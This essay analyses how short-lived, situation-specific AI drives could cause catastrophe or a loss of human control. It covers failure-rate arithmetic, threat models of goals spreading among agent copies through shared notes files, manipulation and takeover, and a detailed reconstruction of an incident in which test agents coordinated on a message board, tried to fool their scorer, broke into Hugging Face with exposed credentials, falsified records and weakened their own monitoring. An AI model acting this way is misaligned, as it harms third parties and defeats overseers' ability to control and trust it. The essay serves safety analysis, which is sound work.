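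Context-bound drives could therefore be enough to cause a recoverable disaster, if their effects push in the same direction, persist, and go uncorrected for long enough. People would ordinarily start to repair the damage once they understood it, so a permanent loss of human control also requires something that prevents repair, such as complete dependence on the AIs, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, or a later AI with steadier aims. Small failures could help cause any of these, but the drives behind them do not by themselves make the loss of control permanent.

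## Could a context-bound drive cause a catastrophe in a few actions?

Opening a random sample of valves each month could have exposed Ostrand's unreliable reports, but it would not have saved the town next to the plant, where a single action led to an explosion within hours.

When small errors accumulate, their total matters, and errors in opposite directions can sometimes offset each other. At a critical juncture, good actions can't offset a bad one. If an agent installs 9,999 updates perfectly and the next one causes an explosion that destroys part of a town, the earlier updates don't reduce the damage. The outcome depends on the worst action, so the agent's average behaviour matters less than its chance of going badly wrong even once.

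Average losses can even make the more dangerous agents look safer. Suppose one group of Ostrand's agents hides faults that cost $4,000 a day. Another group makes no ordinary mistakes, but each day it has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $2 billion explosion. Its expected cost is $2,000 a day, so it looks twice as safe. Ostrand could absorb the first group's losses for years, but it might not survive a single explosion. For the same reason, Christiano's low-stakes bound offers no useful guarantee here.

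### The chance of at least one failure

Let p be the chance that an agent fails disastrously at one critical decision, so its chance of getting through that decision safely is 1 − p. If the outcome of one decision doesn't affect the chances at the next, these chances multiply, and the agent has a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of getting through n decisions safely. The chance of at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

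The table uses an invented failure rate of 1 in 100,000. The last column adds an independent check that stops 99% of failures, which lowers the effective rate to 1 in 10 million.

| Critical decisions | Chance of a failure, no check | Chance of a failure, with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 10% |

Over 100,000 decisions, the agent fails once on average. The chance of at least one failure is 63% rather than 100% because the agent might fail more than once or not at all.

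The last column assumes that the check catches this agent's failures as well as it catches failures in general. But a check run by a copy of the same model may misread the same input for the same reason. If half of the agent's failures come from such shared blind spots, and the copy stops none of these and 99% of the others, the chance of a disaster over 100,000 decisions is about 40%, not 1%. If all of the failures come from shared blind spots, the copy stops none of them and the chance is 63% again.

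A model from another company may be less independent than it seems. Amodei notes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI companies broadly share training and alignment methods, which may therefore fail together. A simple mechanical limit, such as a valve that opens when the pressure gets too high, doesn't share a language model's blind spots, though it may have other faults.

The formula also assumes that the agent's failures are independent. Suppose instead that the 100,000 decisions come in 1,000 batches of 100, and that the agents in each batch either all fail or all succeed. If each batch has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance of any failure falls to about 1%, but a failure now means 100 disasters at once. People might recover from one destroyed plant more easily than from 100 on the same day, so the lower chance of failure is not necessarily an improvement.

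A context-bound drive that is rarely active is a poor basis for a takeover, but it is also hard to find. With such a drive, p is an average over very different situations. An agent might be perfectly safe at 9,999 critical decisions out of 10,000 and have a 10% chance of disaster at the remaining one, where something activates the drive. Its average failure rate is still 1 in 100,000. If developers test it on 1,000 randomly chosen decisions, they have about a 10% chance of including the dangerous situation and only about a 1% chance of seeing a failure.

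If an agent gets through N trials without a failure, a statistical rule of thumb puts its failure rate below 3/N with 95% confidence. Developers would need about 300,000 trials without a disaster to show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, and about 30 million to show that it is below 1 in 10 million. The trials would also have to resemble the agent's real decisions, including the rare ones that activate the drive.

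### Three critical junctures

The formula does not establish whether decisions this critical exist or whether people would let AIs make them. A local drive could plausibly do great damage in areas such as military warning, critical infrastructure and the training of new AI models.

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre that watched for American missiles. A satellite system reported one launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought the United States was unlikely to start a war with only five missiles, and partly because he did not fully trust the new system. He was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Nobody knows whether a different report would have led to war. Petrov could not launch missiles himself, and Soviet leaders would still have had to decide what to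 do, with very little time.

Suppose an AI does Petrov's job. Its granted power is the authority to judge whether an alarm is real, and commanders' trust in its judgement. It also has leverage, because two countries keep nuclear weapons ready to launch and a short message could set off a war. During training, most alarms came from exercises simulating an attack, so the AI learned a drive to give the answer expected in an exercise. When five missiles appear on the screen, it confidently reports an attack. It doesn't want a war, and the drive would become inactive after the alert.

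A nuclear war would be a recoverable disaster or worse, depending on how many weapons the two sides used and how badly the war damaged harvests around the world. Human officers also make mistakes, and an AI that combined information from more sensors might make fewer. But if a country used the same model at every warning post, the same reflection could fool every copy, with no officer like Petrov there to disagree.

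An AI that runs a power grid might have the authority to redirect electricity, change safety limits and dismiss alarms. A few of its actions could have large effects because power stations are connected, and one failure can overload the others. The drive could be the same as at Ostrand, where an agent acted to get a check to pass. If an alarm kept interrupting a routine test, the AI might disable the protection behind it, and a fault that the protection would have contained could then spread across the region.

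Most blackouts end within days. A long one in winter could kill many people by cutting power to heating, water systems and hospitals, but the rest of the world could send help and people would remain in charge. Such a blackout could contribute to a permanent collapse if it struck a society already close to breaking down, as in Kasirzadeh's scenario.

Training a *successor model*, a new AI that will replace or improve on the present one, could lead to the worst outcome. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code, and that the current generation might be only one or two years from building the next on its own. An AI building its successor would have the authority to choose the training data, write the tests and decide whether the new model passed.

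Suppose a safety test on a new model keeps failing and holds up the project. An agent with a drive to finish its task decides that the test is faulty and removes it, but the test was correctly detecting a dangerous flaw. This one action could have a large effect because the company may run millions of copies of the finished model, each with the same flaw. One of the OpenAI agents in the October 2026 incidents did something milder when it removed a program's monitoring to match a reference version.

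Removing the test could lead to extinction or a permanent loss of control if the successor had lasting aims and was capable enough to pursue them, even if the agent that removed the test had neither such aims nor such capability. Developers would usually have some time to find the flaw by testing the new model again, and they could then withdraw it. The removal causes a concentrated failure only if the successor does irreversible harm, or becomes too powerful to correct, before anyone finds the flaw.

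### The first critical try

A common point in arguments about AI risk is that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try". Carlsmith (2024) distinguishes a broad and a narrow meaning of this phrase in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*.

In the broad sense, an action is a critical try if it relies on an assumption that would lead to disaster if false. Someone who drinks from a new bottle of water, for example, assumes that it contains no deadly poison. They couldn't learn from being wrong, but they have no reason to worry, because poison is so unlikely. Carlsmith's point is that being unable to learn from a failure doesn't make the failure likely.

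The narrow sense refers to the first time that AIs have a decisive strategic advantage. Before then, people are safe from a takeover because the AIs could not succeed if they tried. Afterwards, people's safety depends on what the AIs choose to do. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* describes four forms that this advantage could take:

- **Unilateral:** one AI could take over without the cooperation of any other AI.
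- **Coordination:** a group of AIs could take over by working together, and they are able to do so.
- **Short-term correlation:** people would lose control if a group of AIs all sought power within a short period, even without coordinating.
- **Long-term correlation:** the same would happen if they did so over a longer period.

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI ever has the unilateral advantage. He considers the coordination form harder to avoid, because people may need some AIs to guard against others, and all of them together might be strong enough to take over. Stopping AIs from communicating could remove the coordination form but not short-term correlation, since a war or a natural disaster could give many AIs a reason to seek power at the same time. Long-term correlation gives people more time to notice and respond.

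In all four forms, AIs seek power. The AI that misreads a satellite alarm does not, so the narrow sense excludes it. The broad sense includes it because the officials who install it rely on the assumption, that day and every day after, that nothing it sees will activate a dangerous drive. Carlsmith similarly argues that if a failure must never happen, people have to avoid it on every try, not only the first.

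People sometimes get difficult things right on the first try. Carlsmith's example is the Moon landing, where engineers learned what they needed from similar but less dangerous work. He thinks the central worry about AI is that this method might not work, for instance because AIs would deliberately behave well in rehearsals. An AI whose only unwanted motives are short-lived and context-bound has much less reason to do this, but it could still behave well in every rehearsal because none of them contained whatever activates its drive.

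Training may have the same gap. Agents that learn to write software can usually try again after a mistake, often receive clear instructions, and rarely face situations where one careless act is disastrous. Suppose that looking for hidden dangers takes time worth 0.01 points of reward, and that an agent that doesn't look makes a mistake once in every 1,000 attempts and loses one point each time. That is an average loss of only 0.001 points, so the agent learns not to look, even though the same mistake at a real plant might do harm equivalent to losing a million points, or an average of 1,000 points per attempt.

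An agent that causes a catastrophe in a few actions may have good aims. It might read a warning at the start of a long task and lose track of it hours later, or fail to ask a question that would have revealed the danger. If repeating the warning just before the decision changes what the agent does, it had probably lost track of the warning. If giving the agent an easy way to ask for information prevents the failure, it probably lacked a fact. Failures that persist after both changes are stronger evidence of an unwanted drive.

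Developers could add simulated disasters to training and teach agents to stop before any action they cannot undo. But agents may behave differently if they know a disaster is simulated. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's pre-release tests as tests. When researchers altered a test model's internal workings to make it believe nobody was evaluating it, it became more misaligned.

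### Can people withhold the authority?

Optimists can reply that people will let AIs make very few critical decisions, and that AIs can become reliable enough at the ones they do make. In the formula, the first reply is about n and the second is about p.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend the first reply in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that organisations will not trust a system with consequential decisions until it has proved reliable in less critical ones. In their example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owner will shut it down and its makers will redesign it, so it would never progress to running a factory.

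Narayanan and Kapoor argue this partly from evidence that people have been slow to adopt AI where mistakes are dangerous. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do or what will happen to them, such as whether a person will commit a crime. Most of these rely on statistical methods that are decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because more complex models are harder to test for every condition they might be used in. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because developers could not let them learn from crashes on public roads.

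Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend established safety methods. Under the principle of *least privilege*, each agent has access only to what it needs for its task, so an agent that installs updates at Ostrand would have no login for the shutdown system. A *fail-safe* returns a machine to a safe state when something goes wrong, so the plant would stop by itself if its protection stopped working. These methods work whatever the agent wants, so they could have prevented the explosion even if no one had discovered the drive.

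The argument that earlier tests would reveal a dangerous drive is weaker when the drive is context-bound. A robot that steals whenever stealing is quicker will probably do so early on, but one whose drive is active only during emergencies could pass years of ordinary tests. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results depended partly on information that would not be available when doctors needed a warning. They use the case to explain why adoption is slow, but it also shows that a flawed tool can reach hospitals after doing well in tests.

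Their reply is strongest for power grids and chemical plants, where regulators already set safety standards and engineers know how to limit the damage from a single fault. It doesn't cover military warning, because the essay explicitly excludes military AI. An officer could still be required to approve every decision, but Narayanan and Kapoor accept that human approval can become a rubber stamp when people have to review everything. This would be a serious problem at a warning post, where an officer might have only minutes to disagree with a confident AI.

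Their argument also fits the training of successor models poorly. They expect risks to come mainly from deployment, the use of AI in the wider world, and think society's slow adoption of AI will limit those risks. But an AI company can use its own models to develop the next ones without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt anything. Amodei writes that some of the strongest engineers he has met now hand over almost all their coding to AI. The OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring had access to it, which least privilege would normally rule out. METR's judgement that agents at AI companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment also suggests that these companies restrict access less carefully than the reply assumes.

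Narayanan and Kapoor recognise another exception. Companies usually have a financial reason to prevent accidents, but this gives little protection if one company is so large that its first serious accident is a catastrophe. In their example, a single AI agent controls almost every consumer device and causes an enormous loss of data. They see such concentration of power as the bigger problem and recommend spreading control more widely.

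Regulation often improves after an accident. Automated trading is thought to have contributed to a sudden fall in share prices in the Flash Crash of 2010, and regulators responded with new limits on trading. This works when people are still alive and able to learn after the first failure, but they might not be if it happened at Petrov's post.

People can therefore withhold dangerous authority from AIs, and in some industries they probably will. The reply is least convincing where competition is intense and outsiders can see little, as in armed forces and AI companies.

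### Can an AI reject dangerous options without human-like motives?

The second reply comes from Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training will leave AIs with a tangle of strange drives and that these will lead to disaster. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that AIs will have such drives but doubts that they will lead to disaster.

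He accepts that strange drives would be very dangerous in an AI that tried to reshape the whole future according to its own values, because even a small flaw in those values could ruin the result. But he thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions and refuse to go rogue. Such an AI only needs to reject dangerous options in the situations it actually meets, so it doesn't need to share human values exactly.

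Carlsmith compares rejecting dangerous options to recognising cats. An image classifier may work very differently from human vision, and it can misclassify carefully altered pictures that would not fool a person. It can still recognise most ordinary cats, even in kinds of picture it did not see in training. Creating the most catlike image possible is a much harder test of how the classifier represents cats, because any oddity in that representation may affect the result. Rejecting dangerous options seems to him more like the recognition task, so he expects small oddities to matter less.

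He also imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty" instead of honesty. The two concepts agree throughout training but differ in some unusual cases. This AI will still behave safely if the two concepts also agree whenever a lie would be dangerous. Two honest people may likewise disagree about a few strange hypothetical cases and both still be trustworthy in daily life.

On this view, a context-bound drive need not be dangerous. Ostrand's agent could keep its odd desire for checks to pass as long as it also refused to disable safety equipment. Carlsmith adds that current AIs behave fairly well in many situations that differ from their training. He thinks people who treat strange failures as evidence that alignment is hard should also count the many cases where nothing went wrong.

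Carlsmith's reply is mainly about AIs that might seek power, which can usually refuse safely. Other critical decisions may have no safe answer. An AI at a warning post that never reports an attack cannot cause a war through a false alarm, but it is useless if the attack is real. An AI that runs a power grid may have to cut off one city to save the rest. It has to judge the facts correctly as well as have acceptable motives. Carlsmith warns of a similar trade-off, in which a prohibition with too little weight may give way under pressure, while one with too much could make the AI too cautious to be useful.

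Reliability is another difficulty. An accuracy of 99.9% is very good for a cat classifier, but an AI with the same record would make about 100 disastrous mistakes in 100,000 critical decisions. Carlsmith agrees that standards must be "radically higher" for AIs that might destroy the world. He also hopes that if a few copies of an AI go rogue on unusual inputs, people could use the many well-behaved copies to deal with them. Those copies could help against an AI that escapes and spends weeks gathering power, but they would be too late to prevent an explosion or a false report of an attack.

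The hardest step is what Carlsmith calls the leap from safe to dangerous inputs. Developers can train and test an AI while it has no real opportunity to go rogue, but at some point they may give it one and have to hope it keeps behaving well. He thinks developers could keep this step small by testing each AI at the same level of ability it will have in use. Strange motives would still make its behaviour harder to predict. He is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he writes that "we should be trying extremely hard not to bet on it".

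Recent evidence supports his caution. The OpenAI agents noticed the choice about their monitoring and made it badly, and his reply holds only if AIs avoid that kind of mistake. Developers may be able to build AIs that choose better, but Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that refusals in conversation would not be enough to show that they had succeeded.

The two replies are stronger together. If people reduce the number of critical decisions from 100,000 to 1,000 and developers reduce the failure rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, the chance of a disaster falls from 63% to 0.1%. An independent check could reduce it further. This depends on people keeping AIs away from most critical decisions and correctly measuring very low failure rates. People may not manage either, but both are practical goals that don't require AIs to have human motives.

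### Strange behaviour without a plan for power

Amodei rejects the idea that AIs will inevitably seek power, but he points out that training already produces many unexpected behaviours, including obsessions, deception and blackmail in experiments. Some such behaviours will be destructive, and he thinks they could eventually threaten all of humanity as AIs become more capable.

His examples are deliberately odd. An AI might learn from science fiction that AIs are supposed to rebel. It might take a moral idea to an extreme and decide that people deserve extinction because of how they treat animals. Or it might conclude that it is playing a video game that it wins by defeating everyone else. "None of these are power-seeking, exactly," he writes. An AI in any of these states could be extremely dangerous without valuing power or having pursued it before.

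Anthropic saw a milder version in an experiment where researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, decided that it must be a "bad person", and then behaved destructively in other ways. Amodei stresses that the environments came from Anthropic's real training. He fears that training contains many similar traps, some of which developers will recognise only when it is too late.

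His view supports only part of the case for catastrophe through context-bound drives. He expects the dangerous behaviours to have a "coherent, focused, and persistent quality". An AI that wanted to exterminate humanity would normally need to keep wanting it for a long time, so a drive that disappears after ten minutes would not be enough. But at a critical juncture, a drive needs to last only as long as the action and its consequences require. An AI that briefly mistook a real alert for a game could do great harm at a warning post, though little from an office computer.

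An AI that mistakes a real situation for an exercise may take risks that it would otherwise reject. The agents in AISI's cybersecurity challenge may have been confused in this way, partly believing that they were in a fictional test.

Amodei thinks that *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model, could help with situations that developers cannot test. He compares it to opening a watch that keeps good time and finding a part about to break. In principle, researchers might find a dangerous drive this way before anything activates it. They can already identify tens of millions of features inside Claude that correspond to ideas people understand, and they use some of these methods to check new models before release. But identifying an idea inside a model is far from showing that the model will act safely in a situation it has never encountered.

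## Can context-bound drives combine into a sustained effort?

A drive that lasts ten minutes can do great harm at a critical moment, but an AI that had to gather its own power would need much longer to take over. Context-bound drives could still support a long effort if something outside them kept it going. Redwood Research's essay on fitness-seekers (AIs that want whatever training and selection favour) describes how a spreading goal, an outside actor or a wish for certainty might do this.

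### An ambitious goal that spreads

*Instability*, in the essay's sense, starts when one running copy of an AI takes up an ambitious goal mid-task and passes it on to other copies. This might happen by chance, or because people gave the copy a task so broad that it seemed to call for large changes in the world. A copy that hides a mistake may have to hide the cover-up too, until it has a lot to lose from discovery. An AI that wants reward may also notice that nobody is recording any, and then have to work out what it wants instead. Redwood Research considers the outcome of this reflection highly unpredictable.

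Suppose Ostrand tells an agent to end all safety failures at its northern plants. The agent decides it needs control of the maintenance budget and writes this in a notes file that every agent reads when it starts work. Agents that only want their own checks to pass have no reason to write a competing note, since they gain nothing by changing what other agents want. But the agent with the long-term goal gains a helper each time another copy adopts that goal, so it has a reason to keep adding notes.

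The arithmetic is the same as for an infectious disease. Let R be the average number of other copies that each copy passes the goal to before its run ends. If R is 0.5, one original case leads to 2 cases in total (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ...). If R is 0.9, it leads to 10. If R is 2, the tenth round alone adds 1,024 cases, and the spread stops only when there are no copies left to convert. Keeping R below 1 matters more than making the first case rare, because a goal that spreads easily may need to arise only once.

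A goal spreads among copies of an AI only if they can reach one another, adopt goals from what they read, and keep those goals when their situation changes. The last condition looks hardest for AIs with context-bound drives. But a note in a shared file can help them meet it, because opening the file puts each copy back in the situation that makes the goal seem relevant.

Developers can lower R by removing channels that people cannot read, stopping unauthorised copies from running, and training a character that does not drift easily. They can also keep testing an AI's motives after release, since earlier tests would miss a goal that arises later.

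The essay's example of a trait spreading this way is xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a time often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on the social network X. But adopting a nickname is very different from forming a plan. Redwood Research considers instability currently the most plausible way for AI use inside a company to lead directly to a catastrophic loss of control, though it considers all such routes implausible for now.

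### A modest want that someone else can buy

If developers can easily satisfy an agent's modest wants, so can anyone else. An outsider might promise Ostrand's agents to mark all their checks as passed if each does a small favour, such as sending a login. No agent has to remember the deal once its task is over, because the outsider has the lasting aim and combines the favours. The outsider could also be another AI, perhaps one that has picked up an ambitious goal through instability.

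Redwood Research calls this *manipulation*. It argues that such promises could be credible, because an actor that seemed able to take over could reward its helpers while giving up almost nothing. It also raises the stranger possibility, about which it is quite uncertain, that an AI might receive no offer but guess who will end up in power and act in ways that the winner might later reward.

Both versions assume that the agent cares about rewards from people other than its developers. The stranger one also assumes that a reward can still motivate the agent if it arrives long after the task. An agent that wants today's check on Ostrand's own system to pass would be hard to bribe with the promise of a reward next year.

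Developers could try to train AIs to respond only to incentives from their developers. They could also offer an AI more than anyone else does, by giving it most of what it wants for as long as it appears to cooperate. This is still speculative, and Redwood Research warns that it might make the AI less useful or strengthen any ambitious motives it already has.

### Control as the surest way to get a little

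*Outcome enforcement* requires neither a new goal nor a buyer. Suppose an AI wants one high score and expects a 95% chance that people will give it that score if it cooperates. If it took over, it could record the score itself. Leaving aside any dislike of the means or fear of failure, it does better by taking over whenever its chance of success is above 95%. How much it wants the score doesn't matter, because both options offer a chance at the same thing. If people could make the score 99.9% certain, a takeover would be the better choice only if its chance of success were above 99.9%.

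Outcome enforcement requires an AI so capable that seizing control is a safer way to get what it wants than relying on people. The AI must also keep wanting the same thing until the takeover is complete. If many copies each want a high score for themselves, none may be strong enough to take over alone, so they would have to work together. Redwood Research expects sufficiently capable copies to find a way to do this, but it shares some of the doubt that an AI would take over the world for reward on its current task. It finds the idea more convincing for AIs that care about their success over a long period. But the optimistic argument is about AIs with short-lived desires, so outcome enforcement is a weaker objection to it than instability or manipulation.

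Even a small action taken on a brief drive could lead to a sustained effort if the agent later wants to hide what it did. For example, an agent might start a few unmonitored copies of itself for a modest reason, such as exploring its surroundings. It may then prefer that people not find out, so a drive that was active for an hour could give it a reason to conceal the copies for months.

Early fitness-seekers are expected to cheat visibly, which could give developers evidence to justify slowing down or paying for more careful methods. If developers instead train away each instance of cheating as they find it, they may select for AIs that want to stay in use and hide whatever would get them withdrawn. Satisfying AIs' modest wants may give developers more time, but Redwood Research does not expect it to keep vastly more capable AIs under control.

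### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reconstructed what happened from the agents' messages and written reasoning. OpenAI also published its own technical report.

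The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an AI must exploit a specific software weakness to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of them and meant to keep each one isolated. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

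Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model. These 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help on a system it shared with other agents. Others replied, and within hours more than 50 agents were using the system as a message board. They soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and could have received full marks by submitting it. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent the following days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

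On 9 July, the agent that had started the board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. This second agent divided the work among hundreds of others. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. On 11 July, agents got into Hugging Face's systems, and the share of the board's active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%. Early on 12 July, many agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, and the investigators do not know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

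About 1,200 agents used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents might be responsible.

### What the agents wanted, and what they gave up

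Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
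| Resetting the software under test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents acted mainly to learn how the test was scored, and about 30 mainly to find solutions or earlier attempts. These figures are rough because the investigators had no time to check the sorting in detail.

OpenAI describes the motive differently, as a search for solutions online. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators also believed the agents were after solutions. The accounts are partly compatible, since most agents had both reasons. But many agents already knew their flag or believed their task had no proper solution, so the scorer is the more convincing main target, though in either case the agents wanted to pass the test.

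Some agents risked their own chance of passing by running experiments on the scoring system that could ruin their tasks. Because of this risk, recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One volunteer announced its experiment, and its record ends there. Another still had a large budget and hesitated. After others urged it on, it reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

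That agent believed the scorer would disqualify it anyway because it had already seen the flag. Several other volunteers expected to be disqualified too, so they may have thought they were giving up very little. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment removed its own version minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its task too high. Still, agents often shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues did not notice them leaving the common work to others.

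This much cooperation would be surprising if the agents were pure reward-seekers, since each would care only about its own score. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and the habit may have carried over to the improvised board. The incident does not show whether the agents would have betrayed one another for a reward, because nobody offered them a reward for doing so.

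Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One identified another agent's actions as malicious and decided to take no part in them. A second kept using stolen credentials but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third thought it would be manipulative to email a researcher for access to a dataset and vetoed the plan, although the plan relied on a system the agents had already broken into.

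These scruples usually had little effect. A search of all the records found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting people, and none did. Some thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it or posted their concerns on the message board. In Carlsmith's terms, the agents had some inhibition, but it usually blocked one method without stopping the project.

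### How a narrow drive lasted for days

The third premise of the optimistic argument failed at Hugging Face, where the agents' actions built on one another. The agents had different tasks and separate runs, but a general way to fool the scorer would have helped all of them. They were also in the same situation for as long as the test ran, so a drive active only in that situation could stay active for days.

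The board supplied the memory that individual agents lacked, so when one agent's run ended, others could continue from its notes. The agents developed rules for who owned a piece of work and who could veto a step, and later began signing messages to prove who had written them. These rules worked unevenly. For example, one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal and then went ahead. Even so, Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some results that a single agent of similar ability could not have, even with a very long run.

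Of the ways Redwood Research describes for drives to combine, instability fits best, but only partly. A plan spread through messages, but the agents did not adopt a new final goal. Recruiters pressured volunteers, but mostly by appealing to the good of the group, and explicit trades were rare. The attempts to tamper with scoring resemble outcome enforcement on a very small scale, since the agents were trying to control the process that would decide whether they got what they wanted.

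The agents also gathered power, which context-bound drives are supposed to be worst at. Some of the access they gained outlasted them. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access to one of its systems. They could do this without sharing any goal with the earlier agents.

Nothing suggests that the agents wanted to keep this power for its own sake. The agent coordinating the largest projects appeared to lose interest in Hugging Face once the search there found nothing about its test. When Hugging Face revoked their credentials, some agents decided to wait, and one posted on the board that the route was dead. An AI seeking lasting control would have had a strong reason to look for another way in. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never used the main board.

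In the table of four routes, the incident is closest to gathering power because it involved many actions that served a common aim, although that aim was to pass a test, not to win later control. The harm was also recoverable. According to IBTimes UK, Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently related to this kind of test, and reported no effect on other customers' models or data. But the incident shows that agents can reach the upper left of the table without any of them wanting to rule.

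### A rare accident or a step towards takeover?

OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their work. It traces the behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to get a post on a test website to show a certain time, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine to change the time and was rewarded for doing so. Attempts to reach beyond the intended tools and serious cases of unauthorised communication both became more common over one of the research model's training runs.

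OpenAI also missed warnings. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were already using an improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Tests resumed on 7 July after repairs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the incident mainly as a security issue and later recognised that models had used misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

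If this account is right, better training and security should prevent a repeat. OpenAI reports that, in preliminary experiments, the software and instructions it uses for customers can cut the tendency to attack infrastructure to less than 1% of its previous level. This supports the idea that the drive depends on context, but it is less reassuring about research models, which often run without those protections inside the company building their successors.

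Cotra, speaking for herself rather than METR, is much more alarmed. Compared with the cheating that was typical six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test so that it passed, the incident feels to her more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She expects that within about six months, agents will be able to set up a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company. These agents might then weaken the systems meant to detect them and recruit newer, more capable models. As the company handed over more of its work, the agents could gain control of AI development, and eventually of governments and armed forces that had come to depend on AI.

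Cotra and OpenAI largely agree about what the agents did but disagree about how far it can be extrapolated. Cotra is right that the agents' numbers, cooperation and length of effort all grew at once, and OpenAI's own evidence that training rewarded such behaviour makes the incident look less like bad luck. But her path to takeover requires agents that try to stay hidden from people for a long time. These agents mostly tried to deceive an automated scorer, and searches of their reasoning found only rare and weak signs of wanting to evade human detection. Cotra accepts that they were not trying hard to be stealthy, but thinks they easily could have. Even if they had the ability, the incident provides little evidence that they would have developed a drive to hide from people.

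The investigation could not settle the dispute. Its agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They could not run the research model themselves, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the records. Sol made mistakes and tended to adopt the studied agents' point of view, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

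About 7% of the records contained entries that agents had falsified. The ones Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but better forgeries would have been harder to spot. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report, though the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 in computing credits for the analysis. They also acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their drafting decisions.

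Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors later examined another, simpler possible cause, the way the test was graded, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which draws on an October 2026 Fortune article. Knox thinks the grading was probably one reason for the behaviour. An agent that admitted failure got the same failing grade as one caught cheating. If a pass is worth one point and both kinds of failure zero, an agent that cannot solve its task gains from any cheat with some chance of working. If the test deducted 0.2 points for a caught cheat, a cheat with a 10% chance of success would lose 0.08 points on average.

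Financiarul also describes an Anthropic experiment that supports OpenAI's account of training. After researchers repeatedly rewarded a model for taking shortcuts, it became more willing to break rules in new simulations. In a cybersecurity exercise, it attacked systems outside its task to get the right answers. A drive to exploit loopholes that began in one set of tasks had become active in others.

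On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the incident. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 of these cases public, according to IBTimes UK. The state's attorney general also argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knowingly ran dangerous models in a flawed test environment, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. No court has tested these claims, and the figure of 80 does not mean 80 successful attacks. If the figure is accurate, it was not rare for OpenAI's agents to exceed their limits, but only the details of each case would show how often they did so together.
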